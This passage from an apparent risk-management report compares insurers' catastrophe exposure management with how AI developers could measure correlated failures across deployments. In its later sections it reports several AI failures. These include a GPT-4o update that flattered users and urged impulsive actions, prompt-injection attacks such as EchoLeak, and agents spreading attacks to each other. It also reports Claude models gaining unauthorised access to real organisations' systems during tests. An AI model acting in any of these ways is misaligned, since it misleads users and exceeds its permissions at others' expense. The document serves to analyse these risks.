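- assessments of both the whole firm and its separate units
- both qualitative and quantitative methods

Insurers that scored three or more counted as having sophisticated risk management. In a country with average case numbers, the pandemic reduced return on equity by 1.4 percentage points at these insurers and by 2.1 percentage points at the others. Fung concludes that sophisticated risk management made insurers more resilient.

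The gap of 0.7 points is weak evidence for that conclusion. Fung estimated the two effects separately and didn't report a test of the difference. The published figures imply that the difference is only about 0.8 of its standard error, so it could easily be due to chance. None of the six points depends on whether the insurer knows what it has insured or where. The sophisticated insurers also typically had about eight times the assets of the others, and a large company can spread its losses more widely whether or not it has a risk committee.

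Fung's figures also show how return on equity can mislead. Sophisticated insurers earned 10.2 percent on equity over the whole period, against 7.0 percent for the others, yet the two groups had nearly the same return on assets. Equity made up 24 percent of the sophisticated insurers' assets and 36 percent of the others'. A company with less equity has a higher return on equity for the same profit, but it also has less capital to absorb a bad year. After adjusting for this, Fung still finds a return about 2 points higher at sophisticated insurers. However, Fung expected these insurers to be resilient partly because they hold more equity relative to their debts, and in this sample they held less.

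*The Combined Effect of Enterprise Risk Management and Diversification* (Ai, Bajtelsmit and Wang, 2018) used a better measure, the grades that the rating agency Standard & Poor's gave the risk management of 76 American property and liability insurers between 2006 and 2013. The grades were weak, adequate, strong or excellent. The agency's analysts examined the companies' internal practices instead of counting disclosures. One of their many criteria was "frequent and thorough analysis of concentration", which is closer to exposure management than anything in Fung's score.

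Better-rated insurers had higher returns on assets and higher market values, but the advantage depended on how many kinds of insurance they sold. For an insurer selling mostly one kind, the study's estimates imply that a strong or excellent rating went with a return on assets 5.6 percentage points higher than a weak rating did. For an insurer with business spread across many kinds, the implied return was 0.2 points lower, which is effectively no difference. Ai and colleagues still call the effect positive for such an insurer because they include the benefit of selling many kinds of insurance, which a weakly rated insurer would also get.

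It is also unclear whether good risk management made these companies strong or strong companies could afford good risk management. Every insurer with the top rating for financial strength had strong or excellent risk management, and none rated below BBB+ did. Ai and colleagues tried to separate cause from effect. They predicted each insurer's risk-management grade from its age, financial strength and use of reinsurance, then related the predicted grade to profit. This works only if those three things affect profit through risk management alone. Financial strength probably also affects profit in other ways, such as by attracting customers.

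Earlier research on enterprise risk management and firm value has produced inconsistent results. According to Ai and colleagues, Hoyt and Liebenberg (2011) found that insurers with enterprise risk management were worth about 20 percent more, Pagach and Warr (2011) found no significant effect, and Lin, Wen and Yu (2012) found that such insurers were worth less. McShane, Nair and Rustambekov (2011) found that insurers with higher Standard & Poor's grades tended to have higher market values in 2008. Even consistent evidence of higher share prices would not show that fewer insurers fail.

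Fung also cites Lundqvist and Vilhelmsson (2018) as finding that enterprise risk management goes with a lower risk of default. Default is much closer to insolvency than profit is, but the study's subtitle is "Evidence from the Banking Industry". Banks mostly fail because borrowers don't repay or depositors withdraw their money, so a result about banks is weak evidence on whether an insurer should count the coastal houses it covers.

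Good risk management could lead an insurer to take more risk. In *Insurers risk-taking behaviour in an emerging economy*, Horvey found this among 33 insurers in Ghana between 2015 and 2021. One possible reason is that an insurer that trusts its estimates may feel safe selling more policies with the same capital. The sample is small and from one country, but the finding is a reason not to assume that better measurement makes an insurer less likely to fail.

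### Too few failures to compare

Failures from catastrophes are so rare that even a well-designed study might not detect a large benefit from good exposure management. Suppose it reduces an insurer's chance of failing from 0.6 percent a year to 0.2 percent, as the reinsurance did for the house insurer. Ai and colleagues had 467 observations, each covering one insurer for one year. If half came from insurers with good exposure management, that half would include about 0.5 failures on average and the other half about 1.4, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

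A study of the whole American industry would provide better evidence, but AM Best attributes only 39 impairments to catastrophes between 2000 and 2024, fewer than two a year. One hurricane can also ruin several insurers at once, so the 39 cases are not independent. If the insurers with the worst records happened to be in Louisiana in a year when hurricanes hit the state, poor records would appear more harmful than they are.

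The insurers most likely to fail are also missing from these samples. Fung could use only publicly traded companies, and Ai and colleagues could use only companies rated by Standard & Poor's, which tend to be large. Carrier Management reported that 18 American insurers, including one life or health insurer, became impaired in 2012. AM Best had rated only five of them in the previous three years, and none had a secure rating in the year it failed. A study of large, healthy companies can show which of them earn more, but little about why some small insurers fail and others don't.

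De Bandt and Overton avoid this problem by starting from the failures. They find that failed insurers were generally smaller than healthy ones. Like Marchena, Kaufman and Yao, they also find that property and liability insurers that relied more on reinsurance were slightly more likely to fail, probably because troubled insurers buy more of it. The same could be true of exposure management. An insurer may buy a new catastrophe model because it has just had a bad scare, and a simple comparison would then make the model look harmful.

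De Bandt and Overton worked from company accounts, which don't show how well an insurer tracks its exposure. They mention research by Cheng and Weiss (2012) on hurricane exposure and insurer failure, but how much exposure an insurer has is different from how well it measures that exposure.

Another difficulty is that careful companies may do everything better, so a study could find that good exposure managers survive more often even if exposure management made no difference. De Bandt and Overton also cite Leverty and Grace (2012), who found that insurers with more able chief executives were less likely to fail. An executive who insists on good records of exposure probably also insists on sensible prices and honest reserves. Deleris and Paté-Cornell (2009), in *Failure Risks in the Insurance Industry*, drew on AM Best's insolvency data from 1970 to 2005 and on interviews with 15 industry experts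 and six regulators. They concluded that large shocks such as the September 11 attacks or the cost of asbestos claims do not seem to be the main causes of insolvency on their own, because the factors that weaken an insurer depend on one another.

### When a rating agency made its test harder

The study closest to exposure management concerns a change in how AM Best tests insurers. AM Best had long subtracted the cost of one large catastrophe from an insurer's capital and checked whether the remaining capital was enough for its rating. The catastrophe was usually a hurricane loss expected once in 100 years or an earthquake loss expected once in 250. After the hurricanes of 2005, which included Katrina, AM Best added a second catastrophe to the test. Claims Journal reported AM Best's reasoning that year, which was that an insurer still has all its exposure after a disaster, and another can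 strike before it has had time to reduce that exposure.

The second catastrophe makes a large difference. Without reinsurance, and ignoring taxes, the house insurer with $50 million of capital would have $26 million left after one once-in-100-years storm and $2 million after two.

*Who monitors climate risk of financial institutions?* (Basten and Kartasheva, 2025) examines how American insurers responded. On average, insurers with business in the states hit by the 2005 storms faced pressure on their ratings equal to about 40 percent of one rating step. About half of this pressure came from the harder test and half from the losses.

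Commercial insurers, which mainly cover businesses, moved some of their exposure out of Florida. Those that had been under pressure in 2006 also had lower loss ratios (claims as a share of premiums) between 2010 and 2022. Insurers that mainly covered households instead accepted lower ratings and increased their exposure to catastrophes.

Basten and Kartasheva attribute the difference to who would bear the cost of an insurer's failure. State guaranty funds pay most household claims if an insurer fails, so households have little reason to check its rating. Many businesses have no such protection, or have claims far above the funds' limits, which are at most $300,000 in most states. These businesses may leave an insurer after a downgrade. A one-step downgrade was associated with 6 to 7 percent lower premium growth at commercial insurers, but had no significant effect at household insurers. Regulators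 did not restrain household insurers either, because the regulators' formula for required capital had no charge for catastrophes until 2017.

This is the best evidence that a strict test of accumulated losses can change what insurers do, but it doesn't show that fewer of them failed. A loss ratio can fall because an insurer has reduced its exposure or because it has raised its prices. The commercial insurers also began with more capital and more varied business, so they might have coped better under any rules. All the insurers faced the same test, so the study compares how they reacted to a measurement, not how well they measured their exposure. An insurer gains little from knowing its probable maximum loss if it has no reason to reduce it.

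### Why the good record of 2012 proves little

Only one of 17 insurer impairments in 2012 came from a catastrophe. Anthony Diodato of AM Best credited insurers' closer watch on concentrations, along with reinsurance and their refusal to renew some policies. Buying reinsurance and refusing renewals can both follow from good exposure management. But many other things changed in the same years, so comparing years doesn't isolate the effect of exposure management.

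One catastrophe impairment a year was not far below normal. AM Best counted an average of 25.8 impairments a year over 43 years, and catastrophes' long-run share was about 7 percent, or slightly fewer than two a year. Diodato noted that catastrophes had never been among the top five causes, including in the decades when some insurers tracked their exposure with pushpins, so a low number does not by itself show better tracking. Total impairments also halved between 2011 and 2012, from 34 to 17, and better hurricane records can't explain much of that drop.

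The 2012 figure was also provisional, because regulators sometimes supervise a troubled insurer in secret for a year or more, and AM Best learns of the case only later. AM Best had just added seven property and liability insurers to its counts for earlier years, including two to the count for 1998.

Insurers also had more capital. *A re-examination of the US insurance market capacity to pay catastrophe losses* (Desjardins and Dionne, 2025) reports that the equity of American property and liability insurers grew from $520 billion in 2005 to $803 billion in 2014. For every dollar of equity, they had 60 cents of losses in 2005 and 43 cents in 2014. The paper estimates that the industry could have paid 81 percent of a $200 billion catastrophe in 1997 and 98 percent in 2020, though some of that improvement is due to inflation, which made a $200 billion catastrophe smaller in real terms by 2020.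 An insurer with enough capital can survive a storm it failed to anticipate, so survival statistics don't distinguish it from an insurer that anticipated the storm.

AM Best also applied a harder test to nearly the whole industry from 2006, so there was no similar group of insurers without the test for comparison.

More recent international figures show the opposite trend. Alister Campbell heads the Canadian corporation that protects customers of failed insurers. He said that almost a third of insurer failures in the last few years were related to natural catastrophes, and advised that "you can have too much market share" (DiSabatino, 2025, *NatCat lessons*). Like AM Best's trend, this one doesn't come from a controlled comparison. Exposure management may have become worse, or it may have improved more slowly than storms, building costs and coastal populations grew.

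The corporation's total has also grown too quickly for new failures to explain it. Its first catalogue, in 2023, had about 547 failures since 2000. Insurance Portal's *A lack of insurer failures should not lead to complacency* gives about 965 for the third catalogue, and Recamara's *1,273 insurers have failed globally since 2000, new PACICC catalog finds* (2026) gives 1,273 by September 2026. Most of the additions are presumably older failures that the corporation had previously missed. If it finds some kinds of failure more easily than others, the recorded share due to catastrophes can change without any new failures.

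### Insurers that failed despite modern methods

AMI, a New Zealand insurer, covered a large share of the homes in Christchurch. After earthquakes struck the area in September 2010 and February 2011, AMI's claims threatened to exceed its reinsurance and capital, and the government had to support it financially. AMI did not need a catastrophe model to know that it had many customers in its home city, and it had bought reinsurance against disasters. But it did not have enough for two earthquakes so close together, a kind of sequence that AM Best had added to its test five years earlier.

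The recent failures in Florida are a weaker counterexample. Recamara reports that insurers fail more often in Florida and New York than anywhere else in the world, but the R Street Institute mainly blamed lawsuits for Florida's seven failures between 2017 and early 2022. These failures show that an insurer can model hurricanes and still fail for a different reason. Calling them failures of exposure management would be unfair without knowing what each company's models had predicted and how the company responded.

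Insurers can also create a new accumulation of exposure when many of them use the same good method. Heinrich, Sabuco and Farmer simulated catastrophe insurers and reinsurers, and varied how many different risk models the companies used. When too many companies relied on the same model, they all underestimated the same risks and were more likely to fail together. Reinsurance reduced the problem but did not remove it. A simulation cannot show how often this happens in reality, but this one shows that a practice can look sound at every company and still make the whole industry fragile. A study that compared insurers would not detect this, because they would all have the same error.

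### What the evidence supports

Exposure management probably helps insurers survive catastrophes, provided that they act on the results, but nobody has measured by how much. If an insurer keeps its loss from a given storm below its capital, and its estimate is right, that storm will not bankrupt it. There is also evidence that some insurers reduce their exposure when they might lose customers because of a strict test.

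Better exposure management would probably bring American insurers only limited further benefit. Catastrophes account for about 9 percent of the impairments that AM Best has counted since 2000, so even perfect management of catastrophe exposure would have prevented only about that share. The figure leaves out failures from liability claims with a shared cause, and any insurers that exposure management has already saved.

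## How closely linked are the failures of one developer's deployments?

A developer's average loss is the same whether its deployments fail one at a time or all together, but its worst year is worse if they fail together. Statisticians express the link between two deployments' failures as a correlation, written ρ (the Greek letter rho). It is 0 if the failure of one doesn't change the chance that the other fails, and 1 if they always fail together.

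Suppose a developer has N deployments, each fails with probability p in a year, and every pair has the same correlation. The expected number of failures is Np, whatever the correlation. The variance, which measures how widely the number swings around that average, is

Np(1 − p)(1 + (N − 1)ρ)

Each deployment contributes p(1 − p) to the variance, or Np(1 − p) for all of them. Each deployment is also linked to N − 1 others, and each of its links adds ρp(1 − p). With 10,000 deployments, each has 9,999 links, so even a tiny correlation adds up. *The Flattening* (Hatmi, 2026), an essay written for a Cambridge risk prize, applies the same formula to the mistakes of employees who all consult one AI model.

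If the developer has 10,000 deployments, each with a one-in-1,000 chance of failing in a year, and each failure costs $1 million, it should expect ten failures and a loss of $10 million a year. The standard deviation, the square root of the variance, roughly measures how far a year's loss may fall from that average, and it depends on how correlated the failures are.

| Correlation (ρ) | Expected loss | Standard deviation |
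|---|---|---|
| 0 | $10m | $3.2m |
| 0.001 | $10m | $10.5m |
| 0.01 | $10m | $32m |
| 1 | $10m | $316m |

At a correlation of 1, the developer loses nothing in 999 years out of 1,000 and $10 billion in the other. Even a correlation of 0.01 makes the standard deviation of its losses ten times what it would be if the failures were independent. At that correlation, if one deployment fails, the chance that any particular other one fails rises from 0.1 percent to 1.1 percent, which nobody would notice by comparing two customers.

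Growth does not help much either when failures are even slightly correlated. If failures are independent, going from 10,000 deployments to a million cuts the standard deviation of a developer's losses from 32 percent of the expected loss to 3 percent. At a correlation of 0.01, it stays at about 320 percent.

Even an accurate correlation leaves out important information about the common cause that links failures. The three developers below each have 10,000 deployments, an expected loss of $10 million, and a correlation of about 0.01, but the common causes of their failures differ.

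| Common cause | How often it strikes | Deployments that fail | Loss when it strikes | Once-in-200-years loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | Once in 11 years | 110 | $110m | About $127m |
| Serious | Once in 1,000 years | 1,000 | $1bn | About $18m |
| Total | Once in 100,000 years | 10,000 | $10bn | About $19m |

The first developer has failures only when the common cause occurs. The other two have nine or ten unrelated failures in an ordinary year, and could go decades without any sign that their deployments are linked. A manager who looked only at the once-in-200-years loss would worry most about the developer whose worst possible disaster is smallest. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) proves more generally that two groups of language models answering the same question can have identical error rates and identical correlations between every pair, yet differ in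 how often all the models are wrong at once.

### A floor that more deployments cannot lower

In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026) prove a related result about the worst outcomes. They divide the harm from each AI agent into a part that is independent of the other agents and a part that comes from a shock to the model they all share. They then calculate the expected shortfall of the average harm per agent, which is its mean over the worst 5 percent of cases.

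In the paper's numerical example, the shock has a 3 percent chance of striking and adds one unit of harm per agent. Each agent also causes 0.15 units of independent harm on average. With a very large number of agents, the independent harm evens out to about 0.15 units per agent in every case. The worst five cases in a hundred are then three with the shock and two without. The tail loss is the average over those five cases, which is 0.6 units from the shock plus 0.15, or 0.75 units per agent. The expected harm over all cases is only 0.18. Adding agents brings the tail loss down towards 0.75 but never below it, and a simulation with 2,048 agents gave 0.752. Without the shock, the tail loss with that many agents would fall to about 0.15.

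In another of their simulations, covering a single agent's losses in 99 percent of cases took $2,245. The cost per agent fell to $153 for 256 agents that failed independently, but only to $782 for 256 agents that shared a model. Nagaraj and Lee say that their parameters are illustrative and that none comes from a real deployment, so the fivefold gap between independent and shared-model agents is not an estimate of what any developer faces.

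The floor follows almost directly from the assumption that one shock can reach a fixed share of the agents, however many there are, but its height is harder to determine. If the shock did only a fifth as much harm to the average agent, perhaps because most agents had no power to do damage, the floor in the first example would drop from 0.75 to 0.27. To know the height, a developer would need the probability of a shock and the share of deployments it would harm. Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge that a company may have seen only one such event, or none.

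A common cause can also make each failure more expensive. The formula above leaves out this effect because it fixes every loss at $1 million. Nagaraj and Lee simulated attacks on customer-service agents that simultaneously raised the chance of a harmful action, made the harm harder to undo and extended it to more accounts. Multiplying the averages of these three factors gave an expected loss of $838 per session, but the simulated average was $1,775 because the factors tended to rise together.

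One deployment's failure can also set off another's. An agent that an attacker controls can pass the attack on through shared passwords or by persuading other agents with a message. In Nagaraj and Lee's model, an outbreak stays small as long as each infected agent infects fewer than one other on average. At an average of 1.2, a large outbreak reaches 31 percent of the agents, and at two it reaches 80 percent. Most businesses do not share passwords with strangers, so this kind of spread is probably a greater danger among one deployer's agents than across a developer's customers.

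### What can make many deployments fail at once?

A developer's deployments share more than a model, and each thing they share connects a different set of them.

| Common cause | Deployments it reaches | Deployments it may spare |
|---|---|---|
| Defect in the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) | All that use the model, from their first day | Those whose work never triggers the defect |
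| Bad update | All that receive the new version or new instructions | Those that stay on an older version |
| Serving fault | Those whose requests go through the faulty computers, sometimes for several models | Those served by other hardware or another cloud company |
| Weakness that attackers can reuse | Those that read text an attacker can write | Those that read only trusted text |
| Withdrawn model | All that still depend on the model | Those that have already moved to another |
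| Legal ruling | All that do what the court has ruled on, where the ruling applies | Those in other countries or lines of work |

A defect in the weights makes a deployment fail only when an input triggers it, so the defect may go unnoticed for years, like the danger of asbestos. The same defect might cause a coding tool to fail in the first week and a legal research service to fail two years later. A developer that looked only for failures on the same day would miss the connection.

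Updates can spread much faster. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, started rolling out a new version of its GPT-4o model on Thursday, April 24, 2025, and finished the next day. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts and urged them towards impulsive actions. The problem was clear by Sunday, and late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, but that figure includes all users, whether or not the update harmed them.

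OpenAI had first tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Its automated tests also looked good, but none of those it ran before launch tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway. It later concluded that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, had probably caused the problem together. One was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. Releasing an update to a few users first can keep a defect from reaching everyone, but only if someone recognises the defect while the group is still small.

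The episode is weaker evidence that failures are linked across separate businesses, because the update mainly affected one very large deployment, OpenAI's own ChatGPT. A business that had built its own software on a fixed older version of GPT-4o would presumably not have been affected.

A bad update that Anthropic made in April 2026 affected some products built on its Claude models but not others. InfoQ (2026) reported that on April 16 Anthropic added an instruction to keep final responses to 100 words or fewer, after weeks of internal testing had found no problem with it. Broader tests later showed that the instruction reduced quality by 3 percent in two models, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed it on April 20. It was one of three faults behind a month of complaints. According to ice-ice-bear's blog post *Anthropic's April 23 Postmortem* (2026), all three affected Claude Code,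 Anthropic's programming tool, and two related products, but not the Messages API, which businesses use to build Claude into their own software. A list that recorded only the model behind each deployment would therefore have counted too many deployments as exposed.

Serving faults come from the computers and software that run a model, so the model itself may be perfectly sound. Anthropic had three that overlapped in August and September 2025, according to InfoQ (2025):

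- A routing error sent requests to the wrong servers. In its worst hour, on August 31, it affected 16 percent of requests to the Sonnet 4 model.
- Misconfigured servers corrupted some output from Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 between August 25 and 28, and from Sonnet 4 until September 2.
- A fault in a compiler, the software that translates programs for a chip, affected Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

The symptoms varied between hardware platforms, and Anthropic said the resulting mix of reports did not point to any single cause. A more obvious fault occurred on December 14, 2025, when a network error stopped requests to Opus 4.5 and the Sonnet models from completing. Anthropic fixed it in 78 minutes, according to its *Elevated errors across many models* (2025). An outage hits many customers at the same moment, but they know at once that they have a problem, whereas a deployer that receives a slightly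 corrupted answer may go on using it.

An attacker who finds a reusable weakness can decide when the failures happen. A common method is prompt injection, in which the attacker hides instructions in an email or document and the model follows them. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* cites EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that an attacker could exploit without the user clicking on anything. Deployments are in the most danger when they combine access to private data, exposure to outside text and a way to send information out, and they are much poorer targets for theft if they lack any one of the three. The attacker can send the same text to every suitable deployment at about the same time, so a weakness that might have caused a few scattered failures can cause one large loss.

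If a developer withdraws a model, every deployment that depends on it stops working or has to change. Deployers can usually prepare because developers announce retirements in advance. A sudden withdrawal, after a court order or the discovery of a serious danger, would leave them no time to do so. The replacement may also behave differently enough to break software that worked with the old model.

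A developer's legal liability can arise from something other than its deployments. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over books it had downloaded from pirate libraries, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books. The claim concerned how Anthropic had acquired the books and did not depend on Claude making mistakes for customers, so a list of deployments would not have revealed this exposure. A ruling that a model's answers were unlawful would be closer to the accumulated exposure that insurers manage, since each deployment that gave such answers could produce its own claims.

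### Why a shared defect need not cause equal harm

The same fault in a model can affect two of its deployments differently. One may draft emails that an employee reads before sending, while another can transfer money. They have different prompts and permissions, and their users ask for different things.

Suppose a defect makes a model approve any invoice that contains a certain phrase. All 10,000 deployments have the defect, but only 2,000 handle invoices, and only 500 of those can pay one without a person's approval. If 100 of the 500 receive an invoice with the phrase before the developer fixes the defect, the 100 failures cost $100 million at $1 million each. That is a hundredth of the $10 billion it would cost if every deployment failed, but ten times the developer's expected annual loss.

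Anthropic's 2025 routing error had very unequal effects. It affected less than 0.0004 percent of requests on Google's Vertex AI, a cloud service that also offers Claude, between August 27 and September 16, according to a figure from Anthropic's own report that a Hacker News reader quoted. This figure covers three weeks, while the 16 percent for Sonnet 4 covers only the worst hour, so the two are not directly comparable. Still, a business that used Claude through Google would probably have noticed nothing, as that reader said of their own company's account.

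Failures in Anthropic's 2026 cybersecurity tests had a common cause outside the model. Each test required a Claude model to break into a fictional computer network and find a hidden piece of information. Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have got online and found three incidents in which a model gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. All three involved the test environment of one outside partner, Irregular. The incidents spanned six runs, about one in every 23,500, and involved Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal research model, TechSpot reported.

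An average of one run in 23,500 would badly mislead anyone who treated the runs as independent, because the six runs behind it all came from the same partner's environment. They involved three different models, so sorting them by model would also have hidden what they had in common. But the same fault did not always produce the same behaviour. According to Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies*, Anthropic said that only the most recent model recognised that its target was real and stopped without being told to. Anthropic also warned that these were isolated incidents and not a controlled comparison.

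These were tests, not customers' deployments, and the models ran without the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic puts on its released models, so the rate cannot be applied to ordinary use. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also mentions a separate incident at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online. The testers had deliberately given it internet access, so the misconfiguration cannot explain every case.

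Human review is often the main reason to expect that a defect will do less harm in some deployments than in others, but it helps only if reviewers notice mistakes. Hatmi cites a preprint with 1,372 participants, in which 79.8 percent followed an AI's recommendations even when the AI was wrong. Correct advice raised accuracy by 25 percentage points and wrong advice lowered it by 14, but people became more confident either way. If reviewers at 10,000 businesses each had a one-in-five chance of catching the same mistake, about 8,000 of them would miss it. Participants in an experiment may be less careful than an accountant who is responsible for a payment, so reviewers in some deployments could catch a much larger share of mistakes. But a developer should not assume that a deployment is safe just because a person has to approve what the AI does.

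### Do language models make the same mistakes?

Several studies have measured how often different language models make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to thousands of multiple-choice questions and measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. On one public leaderboard, with 71 models, the average pair did so 60 percent of the time, while choosing at random among the wrong answers would have produced a match 33 percent of the time. On another, with 349 models, the average pair matched 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent for random choice.

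Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, by about 7 percentage points on the larger leaderboard and 2 on the smaller. More accurate models also had more similar errors, even when different companies built them. One reason may be that accurate models get only the hard or misleading questions wrong, and the same questions mislead their competitors. Kim and colleagues tried to allow for this by counting only identical wrong answers, but a question with one tempting wrong answer would still produce agreement.

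Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested whether a second model can be relied on to catch the first one's mistakes. They gave true and false statements to 15 models with publicly available weights and used a simple classifier to read from each model's internal activity whether it treated a statement as true. The correlation between errors was 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. That difference hardly mattered in practice, because two models from the same family both accepted a false statement 9.8 percent of the time, compared with 8.9 percent for two from different families. With another type of classifier, pairs from different families did slightly worse than pairs from the same family. Each model's accuracy mattered at least as much as whether the two were related.

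Correlations between pairs also give an incomplete picture, as the three imaginary developers above showed. Chen tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems and found that every model failed on 5.2 percent of them. The correlations between pairs of models implied only about 2 percent. The 5.2 percent represents just 17 problems, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 8 percent. An error in the answer key would also make all 67 models look wrong together. But Chen found a similar excess in programming tasks, where a computer checked the answers by running the code. If deployments behave the same way, a developer that estimated its worst case from pairs of customers would underestimate it.

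These studies compared different models on the same questions, whereas a developer has many copies of one model, and its customers ask them different questions. It would therefore be a mistake to put 0.36 into the formula at the start of this section. Doing so would give the developer with 10,000 deployments a standard deviation of $190 million. The correlation was measured on statements that both models had to judge. Models got these wrong far more often than one time in 1,000, and a wrong answer on a test is not equivalent to a $1 million loss.

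The results suggest that a developer should be cautious about treating its models as separate risks. Models from one company or family tend to make more similar errors, so customers on last year's model and this year's may share a weakness. Customers who switch to a competitor to avoid a shared defect may also gain less than they expect.

Kim and colleagues cite a study closer to the developer's case. Wu and colleagues (2024) found that the programs a single model writes vary less than the programs it learned from, and that changing the prompt or the randomness setting did not solve this. The study did not measure failures, but it suggests that two software companies using the same model could end up with the same security flaw even if they asked for different programs.

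Copies of one model should make more similar mistakes on the same input than two different models would. But a hospital and an airline rarely give a model the same input, so the failures of their deployments could be almost unrelated on an ordinary day. A bad update could still make both deployments fail on the same day.

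## What could a developer count, model and limit?

A developer could follow the insurer's routine, starting with a list of deployments and ending with a limit and a rule for what to do when an estimate exceeds it. Most of this is record-keeping, but working out how likely each event is would be much harder.

### A register of deployments

For a deployment, several facts do the job that a house's address does in a property insurer's records.

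| What to record | What the developer learns from it |
|---|---|
| Model version, and whether it updates automatically | Which deployments a defect or bad update would reach |
| Route to the model (direct, cloud company or reseller) | Which deployments a serving fault would reach |
| Permissions | What a failure could do without a person's approval |
| Sources of the text it reads | Whether an outsider could attack it |
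| Safeguards switched on | Which deployments lack a given protection |
| Sector and country | Who could be hurt, and which court rulings would apply |
| Worst plausible harm | How much one failure could add to the total |

The entry for safeguards is useful because a developer may not know which of its own filters are running. Anthropic ran 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months without its bioweapon filters, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. A register could cover contractors' use of the model as well as customers'.

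A developer could estimate the worst plausible harm by borrowing from Nagaraj and Lee, who adapt a formula that banks use for loans. They multiply the probability that an agent takes a harmful action by the severity of the harm and by the agent's "blast radius", meaning how much it can reach. The register needs only severity and blast radius. If an agent can pay up to $5,000 per invoice and could pay ten bad invoices before anybody checked the bank statement, the worst plausible harm is $50,000. Leaked medical records and physical injuries are harder to convert into money, and it would be more honest to keep separate totals for them.

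A developer could count deployments that only draft text in large groups, and write a detailed entry for each one that can move money, change medical records or control machinery. Banks similarly sort their models into tiers by risk and spend most of their effort on the top tier.

### What a developer cannot see

A developer knows most about customers who send requests directly to its servers. It can see which model each account uses and how heavily, and often the definitions of the tools the customer has connected. A tool named "pay invoice" shows that the model can pay invoices, but the developer has to ask how large a payment the customer's software allows and whether an employee has to approve it.

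Resold access is harder to count. A software company might hold one account with the developer and sell an AI bookkeeper to 3,000 businesses, and the register would show one deployment instead of 3,000. Cloud companies also sell access to models that other firms built, and may know the buyers better than the developer does. If a customer hosts the model in its own private cloud, its requests may never reach the developer.

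Some customers require the developer to delete their data soon after each answer, which makes it hard to find out later who received a harmful one. Anthropic reported in April 2026 that it had completed an internal study of how changes to its data retention could improve its safeguards.

A developer that releases open weights, which anyone can download and run, has no list of deployments. It can count downloads, but one download may lead to no deployments or to thousands. The developer also cannot switch any of these deployments off.

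Reinsurers had a similar problem before Hurricane Andrew, when they usually saw insured values only as statewide totals. A developer could get more detail by requiring resellers to report totals by model version and permission, without customers' names. Insurers want this kind of information too, and Trout and colleagues suggest that insurers get it from model providers. Some deployments would still be unknown, and leaving them out of the estimate would treat them as harmless. It would be safer to assume that they have the same permissions as known customers in the same line of work, or somewhat broader ones.

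### From scenarios to a limit

A scenario consists of a common cause and the deployments it reaches. For example, an update might make agents accept forged approvals, or an attacker might find a sentence that makes a model forward private files. As at Lloyd's, a central team could write a standard list of scenarios, and staff who work with banks or hospitals could add the events that worry them most.

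The estimated loss from a scenario is

L = Σ rᵢ fᵢ hᵢ

where the sum runs over all deployments. For deployment i, r is 1 if the cause reaches it and 0 if not, f is the chance that it then fails, and h is the harm if it does. The register supplies r and h. The developer has to estimate f from tests and past incidents, and if it has no basis for an estimate it can set f to 1. The result is then the total amount exposed, like an insurer's sum of policy limits in one district. The developer can calculate it without knowing how likely the scenario is.

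An insurer compares its estimated losses with its capital. A developer can do the same for claims it would have to pay itself, but deployers and their customers may bear much of the harm, and the developer's finances don't show how much of that harm is acceptable. Nagaraj and Lee argue that AI agents have no analogue of a bank's capital. Where a bank would calculate its capital, they have the firm choose how tightly to contain its agents. The developer's board would then have to set the limit by deciding how much harm to risk, and defend that decision.

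Lloyd's sets one limit for losses before reinsurance and a lower one for losses after it. A developer could copy this by estimating each loss twice, once assuming nobody notices the fault in time and once assuming monitoring works as planned. A large gap between the two estimates would mean that the developer depends heavily on monitoring.

The developer also needs a rule for what happens as exposure nears and reaches the limit. At 80 percent of the limit, for instance, a named executive might have to approve every new deployment of the affected version that can move money. At 100 percent, the developer would accept no more such deployments until it had switched some customers to another version or reduced what the model may do. It should write the rule early, because by the time the limit matters, a large customer will probably be waiting to sign a contract.

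### How often will a rare failure happen?

A developer needs probabilities to get from a scenario loss to a probable maximum loss, and ordinary tests are too small to supply them. If a model receives a million requests a day and each has a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer, it will give one harmful answer a day on average, but a test of 1,000 requests would almost certainly find none.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, developed a way to extrapolate from small tests. They sample many answers to the same request and measure the share that show the unwanted behaviour, which they call the request's elicitation probability, p. Most requests have a p close to zero, and a few have a much higher one. The more requests a model receives, the higher the highest p among them is likely to be, just as the tallest person in a city is usually taller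 than the tallest in a village.

To predict how quickly the worst case grows, they convert each probability into a score,

ψ = −log(−log p)

which rises as p rises. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and other maxima, suggests that the highest scores should lie close to a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the number of requests. Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it.

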